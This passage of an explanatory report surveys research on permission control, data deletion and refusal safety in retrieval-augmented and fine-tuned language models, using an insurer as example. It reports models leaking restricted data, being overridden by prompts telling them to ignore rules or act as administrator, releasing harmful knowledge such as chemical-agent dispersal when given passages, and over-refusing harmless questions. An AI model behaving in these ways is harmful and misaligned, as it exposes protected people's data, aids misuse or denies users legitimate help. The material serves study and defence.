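Even an early filter can fall slightly short of the definition, because restricted files still affect the ranking if BM25 computes its word weights from the whole store. Separate indexes avoid this, but a chunk that several departments share then needs several copies, and ten departments can form 1,023 different groups of readers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example, also about an insurance claims officer, that uses labels for most files, a second filter after the search as a backup, and a separate index for the most restricted class. This would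 suit the insurer, with the salary records in the separate index.

Some newer schemes build permissions into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes one that applies a different secret rotation to each group's embeddings. If Q is a group's rotation and a and b are two of its embeddings, then (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b, so search within the group works as before, while similarity scores between groups become meaningless. But someone who steals the index can still compute exactly how similar a group's documents are to one another.

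If the salaries are in a database, the system can check permissions on individual fields. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the person the question concerns, the business area and the field, all outside the model and before the query runs. The checks also have to happen before the system asks for clarification. If the employee asks about "Meyer" and the system offers a choice of three Meyers with their job titles, it may already have revealed information the employee isn't allowed to see.

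### How records get past a working filter

A filter applies a chunk's permission label even if the label is wrong. Suppose somebody in personnel saves a copy of the salary spreadsheet in a project folder that all staff can open. The indexing software copies the folder's permissions onto the spreadsheet's chunks, and the system retrieves them in response to the claims employee's question, although nobody would have come across the file by browsing. Correcting the folder's permissions does not help until the software updates every chunk. Liu and colleagues cite a system combining search with a graph of linked facts, which remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its labels were wrong.

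Using a second model to catch such mistakes looks unpromising. *ARBITER* (2025) used models to filter by role at several points in the pipeline and made the right decision 85% of the time, which its developers consider too low for deployment yet. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter had a higher F1 score, at 0.93 to 0.94 compared with 0.89 for ARBITER.

Other failures come from how the assistant connects to the company's other software. Many programs log in to a file store with one service account that can read everything. The store's permission check then succeeds for every question, because it is applied to the assistant's account and not the employee's. The assistant has to pass on the identity of the person asking.

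Shared caches cause a similar problem. If a personnel officer asks about the head of department's pay and the system saves the answer, the claims employee may receive it by asking a similar question, without any search. Each cached answer therefore needs the same permissions as the records behind it. Text that users type into prompts can also leak later, which Bodea and colleagues count as a separate risk.

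Summaries can expose restricted content to people who aren't allowed to read the sources. For example, the assistant may write a report on departmental costs from salary records and claims statistics, and the report may end up in the claims folder with that folder's permissions. To be safe, only people who may read every source should be able to read the summary, unless an authorised person has checked and released it.

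### Leaving the decision to the model

A filter is sometimes too coarse, for example when one chunk contains both a repair estimate that a handler needs and a diagnosis that the handler is not allowed to see. Several research groups have therefore tried to control which parts of the prompt the model uses.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hospital records with four staff roles and four permission levels each. The leakage rate is the share of answers that disclosed something beyond the user's permission level. The attacks were prompts telling the model to ignore its rules or to treat the user as an administrator.

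| Control | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | not reported |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 1.0% | 17.7% | 7.8% |
| Permit | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Permit works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Sun and colleagues found that adding a permission rule to the prompt shifts these numbers mainly in a few directions. In Qwen 2.5, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the shift. If h is the list of activations and the rows of a matrix S are the chosen directions, Permit computes z = Sh, replaces z with a corrected z′ that it has learned for the user's permission level, and continues with

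h′ = h + α Sᵀ(z′ − z),

where α sets the strength. The model's original weights stay the same. Permit kept answers for authorised users about as accurate as rules in the prompt did with Llama, and made them much more accurate with Qwen.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use no training at all. They average the activations for sample questions from each department and call the result that department's anchor. If a new question's activations are close to the user's anchor, the model answers normally. If they are far away, it refuses. In between, the software moves them towards the user's anchor and away from the others:

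h′ = h + α(c_own − h) − β Σ(c_other − h).

If the two activations are h = (2, 2), the user's anchor is (4, 0), another department's anchor is (0, 4), α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the result is (3.2, 0.8), which is much nearer the user's anchor.

Attackers who pretended to belong to another department succeeded 8% to 10% of the time against this method, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were only in the prompt. Without attacks, the violation rate was below 1%, but that measure counts restricted terms, so it could miss restricted information disclosed in different words.

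Blocking copied text in the finished answer is not enough either, because the model can state a fact such as a salary in its own words. Liu and colleagues tested software that removes short runs of text matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of 20-token passages, yet an attacker with three questions per document still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

Tighter control can also make a system less useful. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested how models turned questions into database queries for users with different roles, and found that models with fewer leaks often refused legitimate requests.

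These methods can add protection when a user is allowed to read only part of a chunk. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and see Permit as an addition to existing access control. At Permit's 2.5% leak rate, 1,000 such questions would produce 25 leaks, so the insurer should keep salary records out of the claims employee's prompt.

### One set of weights for every user

A fine-tuned model without retrieval has no chunks to filter, so the insurer can apply permissions only by keeping several sets of trained weights and choosing between them.

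In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) train a separate LoRA adapter for each permission group. When a question arrives, software ranks the adapters by relevance and rules out those the user may not use. They tested this with four models of about 7 billion weights on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a permission group. They gave each model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity was from 1.9 to 4.2 for users with access and from 15.2 to 68.0 for users without it.

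Loading only the permitted adapters restricts access as firmly as filtering before a search, provided none of them learned the restricted facts, because an adapter that is never loaded can't affect the answer. Overlapping permissions are harder to handle. The head of personnel may need salaries and claims together, but averaging the two most relevant adapters raised Llama 2's perplexity from 2.4 to 19.5 and Gemma's from 3.1 to 588. Only one adapter had learned each page in this test, so the second could do little but interfere. Separate adapters also can't follow permissions that change daily, such as a rule that handlers may read only the claims currently assigned to them.

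*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents LOCKET, a system that adds a fallback for users without permission. LOCKET trains one adapter on the full records and another, the fallback, on copies with personal details masked. An authorised request starts with a secret key, which the software treats as a single token. A small network uses the model's activations at that token to choose the adapter. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing the user types after the key can change the choice.

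One test of leakage masked a name in a training document and had the model pick the likeliest of 50 candidates. With European court cases, Qwen3-8B picked the right name 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time, but a further test, with Llama 3.2 1B and a separate key for each of three datasets, suggests that the gap between 2% and 7.5% is not a remaining leak.

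| Names from | Right key | Keys for the other two datasets | No valid key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 29.4% | 7.7% and 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 28.9% | 6.7% and 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Enron emails | 40.6% | 8.0% and 3.9% | 6.1% |

An adapter trained only on reviews or emails did nearly as well on the court cases as the masked adapter. Most of the remaining success therefore probably comes from clues in the sentences and from the model's original training.

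Masking does leave other traces. A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it. When the fallback adapter used differential privacy instead of masking, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. A stolen key works until the operator replaces it, which requires retraining only the small network. The network always chose the right adapter in these tests, but the researchers had to search the vocabulary for ordinary tokens that it might mistake for a key and train it to reject them. A lookup table would avoid that problem.

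In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the model to decide whether the user is permitted to receive an answer. The system prompt lists the user's permissions, and each retrieved passage carries a label. Before answering, the model writes down which permission the request needs, which ones the user has and whether they match. The training examples give an answer when they match and a refusal when they don't.

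The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. Under several kinds of attack, the two models with 7 and 8 billion weights gave unauthorised answers at most 0.3% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so up to 9.1% of the time for users with no permissions, and 6.5% of the time without any attack. Authorised users got somewhat worse answers in most tests. Mistral answered 57.0% of general exam questions correctly, compared with 67.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

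Li and colleagues also compared their method with Permissioned LLMs, an earlier design that trains adapters for each permission group. Because that design still answered many restricted questions correctly, they concluded that it did not fully block leaks. This conclusion is doubtful for the exam questions, because users without permission got either the unmodified model or an adapter for another subject, and neither had been trained on the restricted material. The correct answers could have come from general knowledge or lucky guesses. A test with invented records would distinguish these from leaks.

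The written check controls the answer. When the researchers changed it to state a mismatch for an authorised user, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. A false match inserted there might lead the model to answer an unauthorised user. Separate adapters protect the salary records better, and leaving the records out of training protects them better still.

### What the customer can require

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for their original purpose. The organisation may keep data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims, but only as far as that purpose requires. The insurer may therefore have to archive the file on claim 20417 for years, but this would hardly justify keeping it in a staff assistant.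 Article 12 normally gives the insurer one month to tell the customer what it has done.

Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats a model as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant. The first is that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data, and the second is that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities decide case by case and must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

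A model designed to provide personal data about people in its training data cannot count as anonymous. This would include a model the insurer fine-tuned to answer questions about individual claims. A model that learned only a letter style from masked files might count as anonymous, and extraction tests would be part of the evidence. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data in November 2025, so the insurer should check the wording in force.

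### Deletion from a retrieval store

Information from a document can remain available after the document is deleted from a retrieval system, despite the common claim that deletion removes it. If the insurer deletes the customer's file and updates the index, the search should stop finding the file. But her data may remain in caches, saved chats, logs, backups and suppliers' systems, and a cached answer or an old summary can still reveal it.

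The index may also keep deleted embeddings. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used systems for storing embeddings. These systems link each embedding to its nearest neighbours so that a search can move quickly from one to the next. Removing an embedding would break those links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and skips it in results.

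Researchers stored 5,000 texts each in ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, then tried to delete 500 from each system. In ChromaDB, searches no longer returned the deleted texts, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. The index type they used in FAISS has no delete function. Weaviate's storage grew after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the embeddings too, but the researchers could not read its file format.

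The researchers then used a public model to turn deleted embeddings back into text. From 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been guesses, so they also tested 50 deleted texts whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the store, and recovered details from nine. On real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, the method recovered almost nothing. An attacker would need access to the files or a backup, which a chatbot user does not have. But the deleted embeddings still made live searches slightly worse.

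Rebuilding the index without the customer's file removes the embedding from the live copy but not from old backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion. This reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. The method works only if the key is permanently erased, and an ordinary delete command in the SQLite database left it recoverable from disk.

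### Removing a file from a fine-tuned model

Only retraining from the original model without the file meets the definition of deletion exactly. An insurer that does this every month for its manual could leave the customer's file out of the next run. It would also have to delete the old weights and any synthetic restatements of her file, so it needs a record of which source each restatement came from.

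If the insurer trains a separate adapter on each group of files and the customer's file is in only one group, it can delete that adapter and train a replacement on the group's remaining files, leaving the other adapters unchanged. Fleshman and colleagues found this up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on the whole collection. Perplexity on the removed documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. If a customer's details appear in several groups' files, the insurer has to train several new adapters.

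Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by changing the existing weights. A simple version trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and everything else well, by minimising

L(retained data) − λ × L(data to forget),

where λ balances the two aims. The model then stops producing the text, but it may still hold the information in a form that some other prompt or a little more training can bring out. Liu and colleagues note that some studies measure unlearning in retrieval systems by how often the system refuses a question, which does not show that the knowledge is gone.

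Experiments on trained weights justify that concern. Deeb and Roger, in their 2024 paper *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts and then fine-tuned the model on some of them. On the remaining facts, which could not be inferred from the fine-tuning data, the model recovered 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning. All of these facts came from the model's original training. The results suggest that facts learned in later fine-tuning are easier to remove, which would help the insurer.

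Compression can also undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 conference paper, examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each weight in only four bits. Organisations often compress models this way to run them on smaller machines. Newer methods may do better, but the insurer would have to test whether the customer's data stay forgotten after further training and compression before telling her that they are gone.

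### Suppliers that train on prompts

Retrieval keeps the claim files out of the model's weights only if the supplier does not train on the prompts. Major suppliers say they do not, by default, train on business customers' documents, but customers have had no way to check. If a supplier broke that promise, passages from the claim files could influence a model that the insurer cannot inspect or retrain.

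Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, propose an audit for reinforcement learning, which suppliers use to improve models from logged conversations and user feedback. Such training changes a model's style more than its store of facts, so a search for memorised text would miss it. The audit plants a habit instead:

1. The insurer uploads documents containing a rare marker, with questions that link the marker to an odd style, such as a fixed series of emojis near the start of the answer.
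2. It gives better feedback to answers in that style when the marker is present.
3. When the supplier releases a new model, the insurer compares the log-probability of the emojis for documents with and without the marker, and averages the difference over many pairs.

If the supplier trained on the documents, the marker should make the emojis more probable. The researchers tested this on 100 models they trained themselves, half with the documents and half without. Marked examples made up 1% of the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, the audit detected 67% of those trained with them, with an uncertainty range of 33% to 77%. On a second dataset, it detected 60%.

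If half the suppliers had trained on documents, 87% of those flagged would be guilty. If only one in ten had, the share would fall to 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.09) ≈ 43%. A single positive result would then justify questioning the supplier, but not accusing it.

The audit also requires access to token probabilities, which not every supplier provides, and enough marked conversations to make up about 1% of the training data after the supplier's filtering. For the dataset sizes that Chen and colleagues cite, that is about 300 to 1,400 conversations. The insurer could mark that many, but a positive result would not show whether the supplier had trained on claim 20417 in particular.

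## Style, scope and the refusal of harmful requests

Training can give a model a habit, which is why the audit for suppliers that train on customers' prompts works. An organisation can use the same effect deliberately, for instance to give all its letters a consistent style. But training that adds one habit can weaken another, such as refusing to help with fraud.

### Form, scope and harm

The insurer may want to control the form of its assistant's answers (tone, length and layout), their scope (the subjects it covers) and the harm they could do. Scope and harm are easy to confuse. A customer's request for a pasta recipe is out of scope but harmless. An employee's request for a forged repair invoice is about insurance, so a topic filter would let it through.

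Fine-tuning controls the form of answers well, and in BMW's test it made GPT-4o's answers much shorter. Standing instructions in the prompt can also set a tone, and the insurer can try them before fine-tuning because a clumsy letter does little damage.

Retrieval does not guarantee that a model stays in scope, even if the store holds only insurance documents. The search returns its k best chunks even when a user asks for a recipe, and the model can still answer from its original training. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, measured how often this happens. They told eleven models to answer only from the supplied passages, then asked 445 general-knowledge questions, each with five random Wikipedia paragraphs. A correct answer meant that the model had ignored the instruction. The rate was 0.3% for Llama 3 8B, 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.9% for GPT-4o and 28.8% for Phi-3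 Medium.

Measuring the refusal of harmful requests takes two numbers:

unsafe-answer rate = harmful requests the system helps with / all harmful requests

false-refusal rate = harmless requests the system declines / all harmless requests

Many studies report only the unsafe-answer rate, but a system that declines everything has a rate of zero and is useless. The studies often call this rate the "attack success rate", even when the test asks the harmful question directly.

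### How each method can change a refusal

Safety training makes the refusal probability p(refusal | x; θ) high for prompts x that resemble the harmful ones used in that training. Fine-tuning changes θ, so it can shift this probability for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the new training data. The shift lasts until someone retrains the model or removes the adapter.

With retrieval, the probability of refusal becomes p(refusal | q, R; θ), which depends on the passages R fetched for that answer, so any weakening of refusals lasts only for that answer. It can still happen, because if safety training used mostly bare questions, it may not have covered a prompt with five passages and an instruction to answer from them.

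### Safe models with safe documents

It seems reasonable to expect a safe system from a model that refuses harmful requests and a set of harmless documents, if refusals learned on questions alone carry over to prompts that include passages, and if the documents stay harmless whatever the user asks.

An and colleagues tested the argument with 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, such as malware, adult content and misinformation. They put each question to the eleven models without retrieval, then again with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the answers. Eight of the eleven gave clearly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 to about 510, and spread from seven categories to all 16. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the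 paragraphs made almost no difference.

The researchers also had two models check the passages. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer. The table separates these questions from the rest.

| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | With safe passages | With unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
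| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers with retrieval, 81.8% came with safe passages. This figure sounds as if the documents hardly mattered, but it mostly reflects how common safe passages were. The overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%,

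so safe passages account for most of the total even though unsafe ones went with four times the rate of unsafe answers. The better evidence against the argument is the rise from 0.3% to 7.9%, where both the model and the passages were safe on their own.

In a sample of these cases, An and colleagues found that some models put harmless information to harmful use. One turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. Others added harmful details from their own training, although the prompt told them to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that a model given relevant sources treats the request as a summarising task, which its safety training did not cover. A single passage changed some models' behaviour, and more passages generally made it worse.

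Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little. It was safe even though it used the passages well, with the highest accuracy (77.8%) on harmless questions whose answers were in them. Gemma 7B was safe only because it used the passages badly. It declined 22.2% of those harmless questions, often claiming that the passages did not contain the answer.

Some answers counted as unsafe in this test would be normal business for an insurer, since the categories include tailored financial advice and legal advice from someone without a licence. An insurer therefore needs its own definition of harm before it can use such percentages.

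### Whether the content of the passages matters

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information retrieval induced safety degradation in AI agents* that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". If so, adding any text to the prompt would weaken refusals, and checking the documents would do almost nothing to prevent this.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) describes a test that can distinguish between these explanations. A language model wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, so the researchers knew which article contained each answer. They put 346 of these questions to five open models under four conditions: no passages, passages that included the answer, passages on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless passages. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

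| Model | No passages | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, and an accurate answer is not always harmful. Three safety models therefore checked the answers for harm separately, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the accuracy rates, but passages containing the answer again led to the most unsafe answers in all five models, and random passages led to the fewest. With passages on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe answers as without passages, or fewer, while Phi gave slightly more and Qwen clearly more.

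Qwen, for example, refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it was given no passages. Given passages on the same topic, it answered that they lacked the information, then supplied it from its own training. Given random passages, it answered only that they lacked the information.

This test rules out prompt length as the only explanation, because random passages also make the prompt longer. But the good result with random passages does not prove that the models were still refusing because the requests were harmful. In many of those refusals, the model gave missing information as the reason. Without passages, Phi declined one question about causing fatal accidents because the request was dangerous, but with random passages it declined because the documents were about gardening. A model that refuses only because it lacks information may answer once a search finds some.

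The content of the passages is therefore the main influence. Passages on a related topic can also prompt some models to release harmful knowledge from their weights, which agrees with part of what An and colleagues observed. An and colleagues may have found a stronger effect with safe passages because they used general harmful requests, for which many harmless texts can be of some use, whereas each *RAG-Safety-Bench* question was about something in one article. Yu and colleagues' claim could still hold for the agents they studied, which may search and act in several steps.

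For the insurer, this means nobody can certify a document as safe without considering what users might ask. A guide to the usual signs of a forged invoice is useful to fraud investigators, but it would also help someone make a convincing forgery. The permission filter can keep the guide away from most staff, but the investigators' own assistant would still retrieve it.

Tests of the model alone are not enough either. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably be the safest with it, and this was true of Phi-4 in the later test. But Qwen had the third-lowest unsafe-answer rate of the five models without passages and the highest when the passages contained the answer or shared its topic. An and colleagues also used two automatic methods, which both need full access to the weights, to find prompts that made Llama 3 8B comply with requests it had refused.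 Most of these prompts stopped working when the system added passages, so a tester who tried only these would have missed the model's weaknesses in actual use.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

The best-known early result is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, although the training data contained no harmful requests.

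Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked how stable this effect is. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, after removing every question related to safety. They trained each combination of model and collection five times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe instructions. In every combination, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of instructions that the models carried out.

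The size of the increase was less stable. After four passes over Dolly, Llama carried out 73% of the instructions with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 instructions. Results varied even when the researchers repeated the test on the same fine-tuned model. An insurer that trains once and tests once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a change it had made.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the training questions. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, so the cause seems to be new content or wording rather than the training process itself. They cite work from 2024 in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm, which is a problem for an organisation that fine-tunes mainly to teach a layout.

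Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, trained a model to write computer code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Unlike the training material for Alpaca and Dolly, this material was itself bad. The nearest case at the insurer might be a file of old letters that misled customers about their cover. Such letters may not have the same effect, but the possibility is a good reason to read the examples before training on them.

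### Why refusals break so easily

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the unsafe-answer rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples, when the rate with full fine-tuning was 71.2%.

The 75.4% comes from rough training, which also lowered the model's score on a general four-option multiple-choice exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0%, close to guessing. An organisation that checked general ability would probably reject such a model before using it. LoRA left the exam score almost intact, at 65.3% after 5,000 examples, so the rise to 44.8% with LoRA is the more worrying result for an insurer.

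Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. They compared the scores that the model gives to the possible first words of its answer:

margin = highest score of a refusing word − highest score of a complying word.

If "Sorry" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 10, the margin is 2 and a refusal is more likely. If fine-tuning raises the scores to 13 and 15, the margin falls to −2 and compliance becomes more likely, even though the score for "Sorry" has gone up. Similarly, when the researchers traced both scores through the model's layers, the refusal score still rose towards the output, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

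They also copied the activations of the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model computes the word scores directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the margin wherever the damage began. After the model had been fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the unsafe-answer rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This quick recovery is more convincing, because ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what a harmful request is.

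Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and took the difference between its weights and the original ones as a "danger direction" V. At each step t of harmless training, they calculated how far the weights had moved that way:

drift(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. While the drift rose from 0 to 6, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A model can therefore seem to tolerate fine-tuning and then suddenly become much less safe, so an insurer has to test the finished model and not just an early version. Wang and colleagues also use V to rate how risky each training example is. This could help the insurer choose which letters to train on, but somebody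 would first have to build the harmful copy.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. In a safe model, harmful requests produce activations that point in a few characteristic directions, which the model uses to refuse. During fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, the match with these directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and the unsafe-answer rate rose from 7% to 41%. The changes were largest around the middle of the network. This need not contradict Guo and colleagues, who place the damage in the last layers, because the layer-by-layer results in *RefusalGuard* stop at layer 24 of 32.

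These three accounts describe the damage differently and may all be partly right. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse may also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. An insurer could face this problem if it trains its assistant to stop refusing legitimate questions about arson claims.

### Repairs and their costs

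RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, protects the refusal directions during training. It leaves the original weights frozen and learns small changes to the activations instead. If δ is such a change and P keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, training minimises

task loss + λ |Pδ|².

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A change of (0.6, 0.8) has a component of (0.6, 0) along that direction, which adds a penalty of 0.36λ. A change of (0, 0.8) adds no penalty, so the model learns the task mostly through changes like this.

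One study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three harmless datasets, once with LoRA and once with RefusalGuard, and measured unsafe answers to three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Unsafe, LoRA | Unsafe, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
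| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The method reduced accuracy by about two points and prevented most of the damage. The improvement is much larger than the nine-point difference that changing the random seed can cause. A larger λ increases protection but reduces learning. In a separate test, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced unsafe answers from 12% to 7% and task performance from 77.2% to 74.9%. The metrics do not include false refusals, so some of the safety could come from the model refusing harmless requests.

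An organisation that already has a damaged model can try to repair it without retraining. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from the original model and build it into the weights of the fine-tuned one. If h is the output of an edited layer, the new output is

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r,

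where Π keeps the part of h that resembles the layer's outputs for harmful requests, and α sets the strength. A harmless request should leave little after Π, so its output should hardly change.

They tested this method, SPECTRA, on five public models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. For a financial model based on Gemma 2, the unsafe-answer rate on harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. For one based on Llama 2, the rate fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and two of the five general attacks worked as often as before. False refusals rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points on 1,000 ordinary instructions. An insurer would need a harder test of false refusals, because its customers ask harmless questions about fires, poisonings and thefts.

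Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used such a test in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their experiment resembles the insurer's repeated revisions because they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Without protection, both models ended up less safe than they began, and much of the variation in the result was associated with the last task.

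They then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task and compared two ways of training on them. One trained the model to give the supplied refusals and answers. The other, distillation, trained it to match the original model's output scores on those examples.

| Change in Mistral compared with the original model | Unsafe answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Training on supplied answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
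| Distillation | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Training on the supplied answers made Mistral much safer than the original model, but also made it refuse far more harmless requests. Performance on the three tasks barely reflected these extra refusals, so an insurer that tested only its usual questions could miss them. The ten-example repair carries the same risk, because good exam scores don't rule out a rise in false refusals. Distillation is the better choice if the original model already refuses the right requests, but it also preserves that model's mistakes.

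Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's findings also give reason for caution about repairs based on a refusal direction. Training on supplied answers moved Mistral's direction further from the original than distillation did, but led to fewer unsafe answers. In Llama, most refusals remained even after the researchers removed the direction. A model can therefore refuse reliably without keeping the original direction, so the insurer should judge a repair by the model's answers.

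The choice of safeguards also depends on who controls the training. RefusalGuard and SPECTRA need access to activations or weights, which a customer of a fine-tuning service does not normally have. Such a customer can still add safety examples to the training file, or use a separate safety model to check questions and answers. The safety model also works with retrieval.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

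None of these experiments compares retrieval with fine-tuning using the same model, records and judge. The nearest comparison is An and colleagues' test of Zephyr, a Mistral model that its developers had fine-tuned and stripped of its safety training. Without retrieval, 38.5% of Zephyr's answers were unsafe. With retrieval, the figure was 38.8%, combining the results for safe and unsafe passages. The same calculation for Mistral 7B v0.3 gives a rise from 20.5% to 37.1%.

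This could mean that retrieval does little extra damage once fine-tuning has removed most refusals. But the evidence comes from one model, whose developers did not fine-tune it on an organisation's records and may not have started from Mistral 7B v0.3.

Figures from separate studies are not directly comparable, even when they concern the same model. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful answer to 41.3% of questions when the passages contained it, and gave unsafe answers to 44.8% after LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples. The first figure is the share of answers that matched a reference text, for questions written to fit Wikipedia articles. The second is the share that another model judged unsafe, on a different set of requests and without any passages. The second figure also depends on the amount of training, and was 2.4% after 100 examples.

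The choice of judge can also change the result greatly. The three safety models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used each flagged between 14% and 20% of all answers. On questions about fraud and scams, however, Llama Guard flagged 14.8%, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. An insurer that relied on ShieldGemma alone, as a judge or as a filter, would conclude that its assistant almost never helps with fraud.

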